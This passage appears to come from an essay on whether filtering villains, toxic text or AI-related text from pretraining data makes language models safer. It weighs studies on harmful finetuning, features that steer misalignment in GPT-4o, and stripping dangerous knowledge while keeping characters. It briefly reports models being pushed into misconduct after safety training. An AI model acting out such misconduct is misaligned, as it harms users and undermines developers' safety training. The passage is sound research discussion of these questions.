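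O'Brien and colleagues doubt that filtering pretraining data would work as well for behaviour as for scientific knowledge. When other researchers filtered out toxic and harmful text, their models were sometimes easier to push into misconduct after safety training than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of those models and found that filtering did not consistently improve resistance to harmful finetuning. They suggest the difference arises because scientific knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity needs no precise knowledge.

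The same reasoning applies to characters. A filter can find a virology paper by its vocabulary, but a manipulative husband in a novel may use only words that a loving one would use. Villains also appear in histories, court reports, film reviews and family advice columns. Wang and colleagues found that the ten features that most strongly controlled misalignment in GPT-4o included ones for sarcastic advice, scathing reviews and first-person narration. Removing everything connected with those features would remove a lot of ordinary writing.

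A model could probably also construct a villain it had never read about. It needs some grasp of lies, envy and conflicting goals to predict people, and a writer can combine these traits to describe a new character. The description would supply in context what the filter had removed, much as a scientific document did for the filtered biology models.

Thoroughly filtering the training data would make a model worse at fiction. Villains make up 2.6% of the nearly 55,000 character portrayals that Yi and colleagues collected, but egoists make up another 27.5%, and many of them also manipulate people. A filter strict enough to catch manipulation would also remove the decent characters who appear in the same scenes. A model trained on what was left would be unlikely to write a good Iago or explain why Othello believes him.

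Detecting harm depends on the same knowledge. A model has to recognise how a swindler gains someone's trust in order to screen messages for fraud, and has to recognise grooming in order to advise a frightened teenager. Tice and colleagues' results suggest that some exposure to bad examples may also help later training work. The timing matters, though, so this doesn't justify adding villains indiscriminately.

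A narrower filter is easier to defend. Tice and colleagues used a list of terms to filter text about AI, which was possible because AI is a topic as well as a type of character. But the filter also removed harmless discussion of AI, and much of its benefit disappeared after post-training.

Developers can also filter out the knowledge that would make a villain dangerous without removing the villain. In the mixture formula, this reduces the harm every character can do, including a friendly narrator, without changing how often each appears. The reduction should therefore hold even in story frames that safety training did not anticipate. A villain written by such a model could still threaten to release a virus, but could not explain how to make one unless the user had put that information in the prompt.
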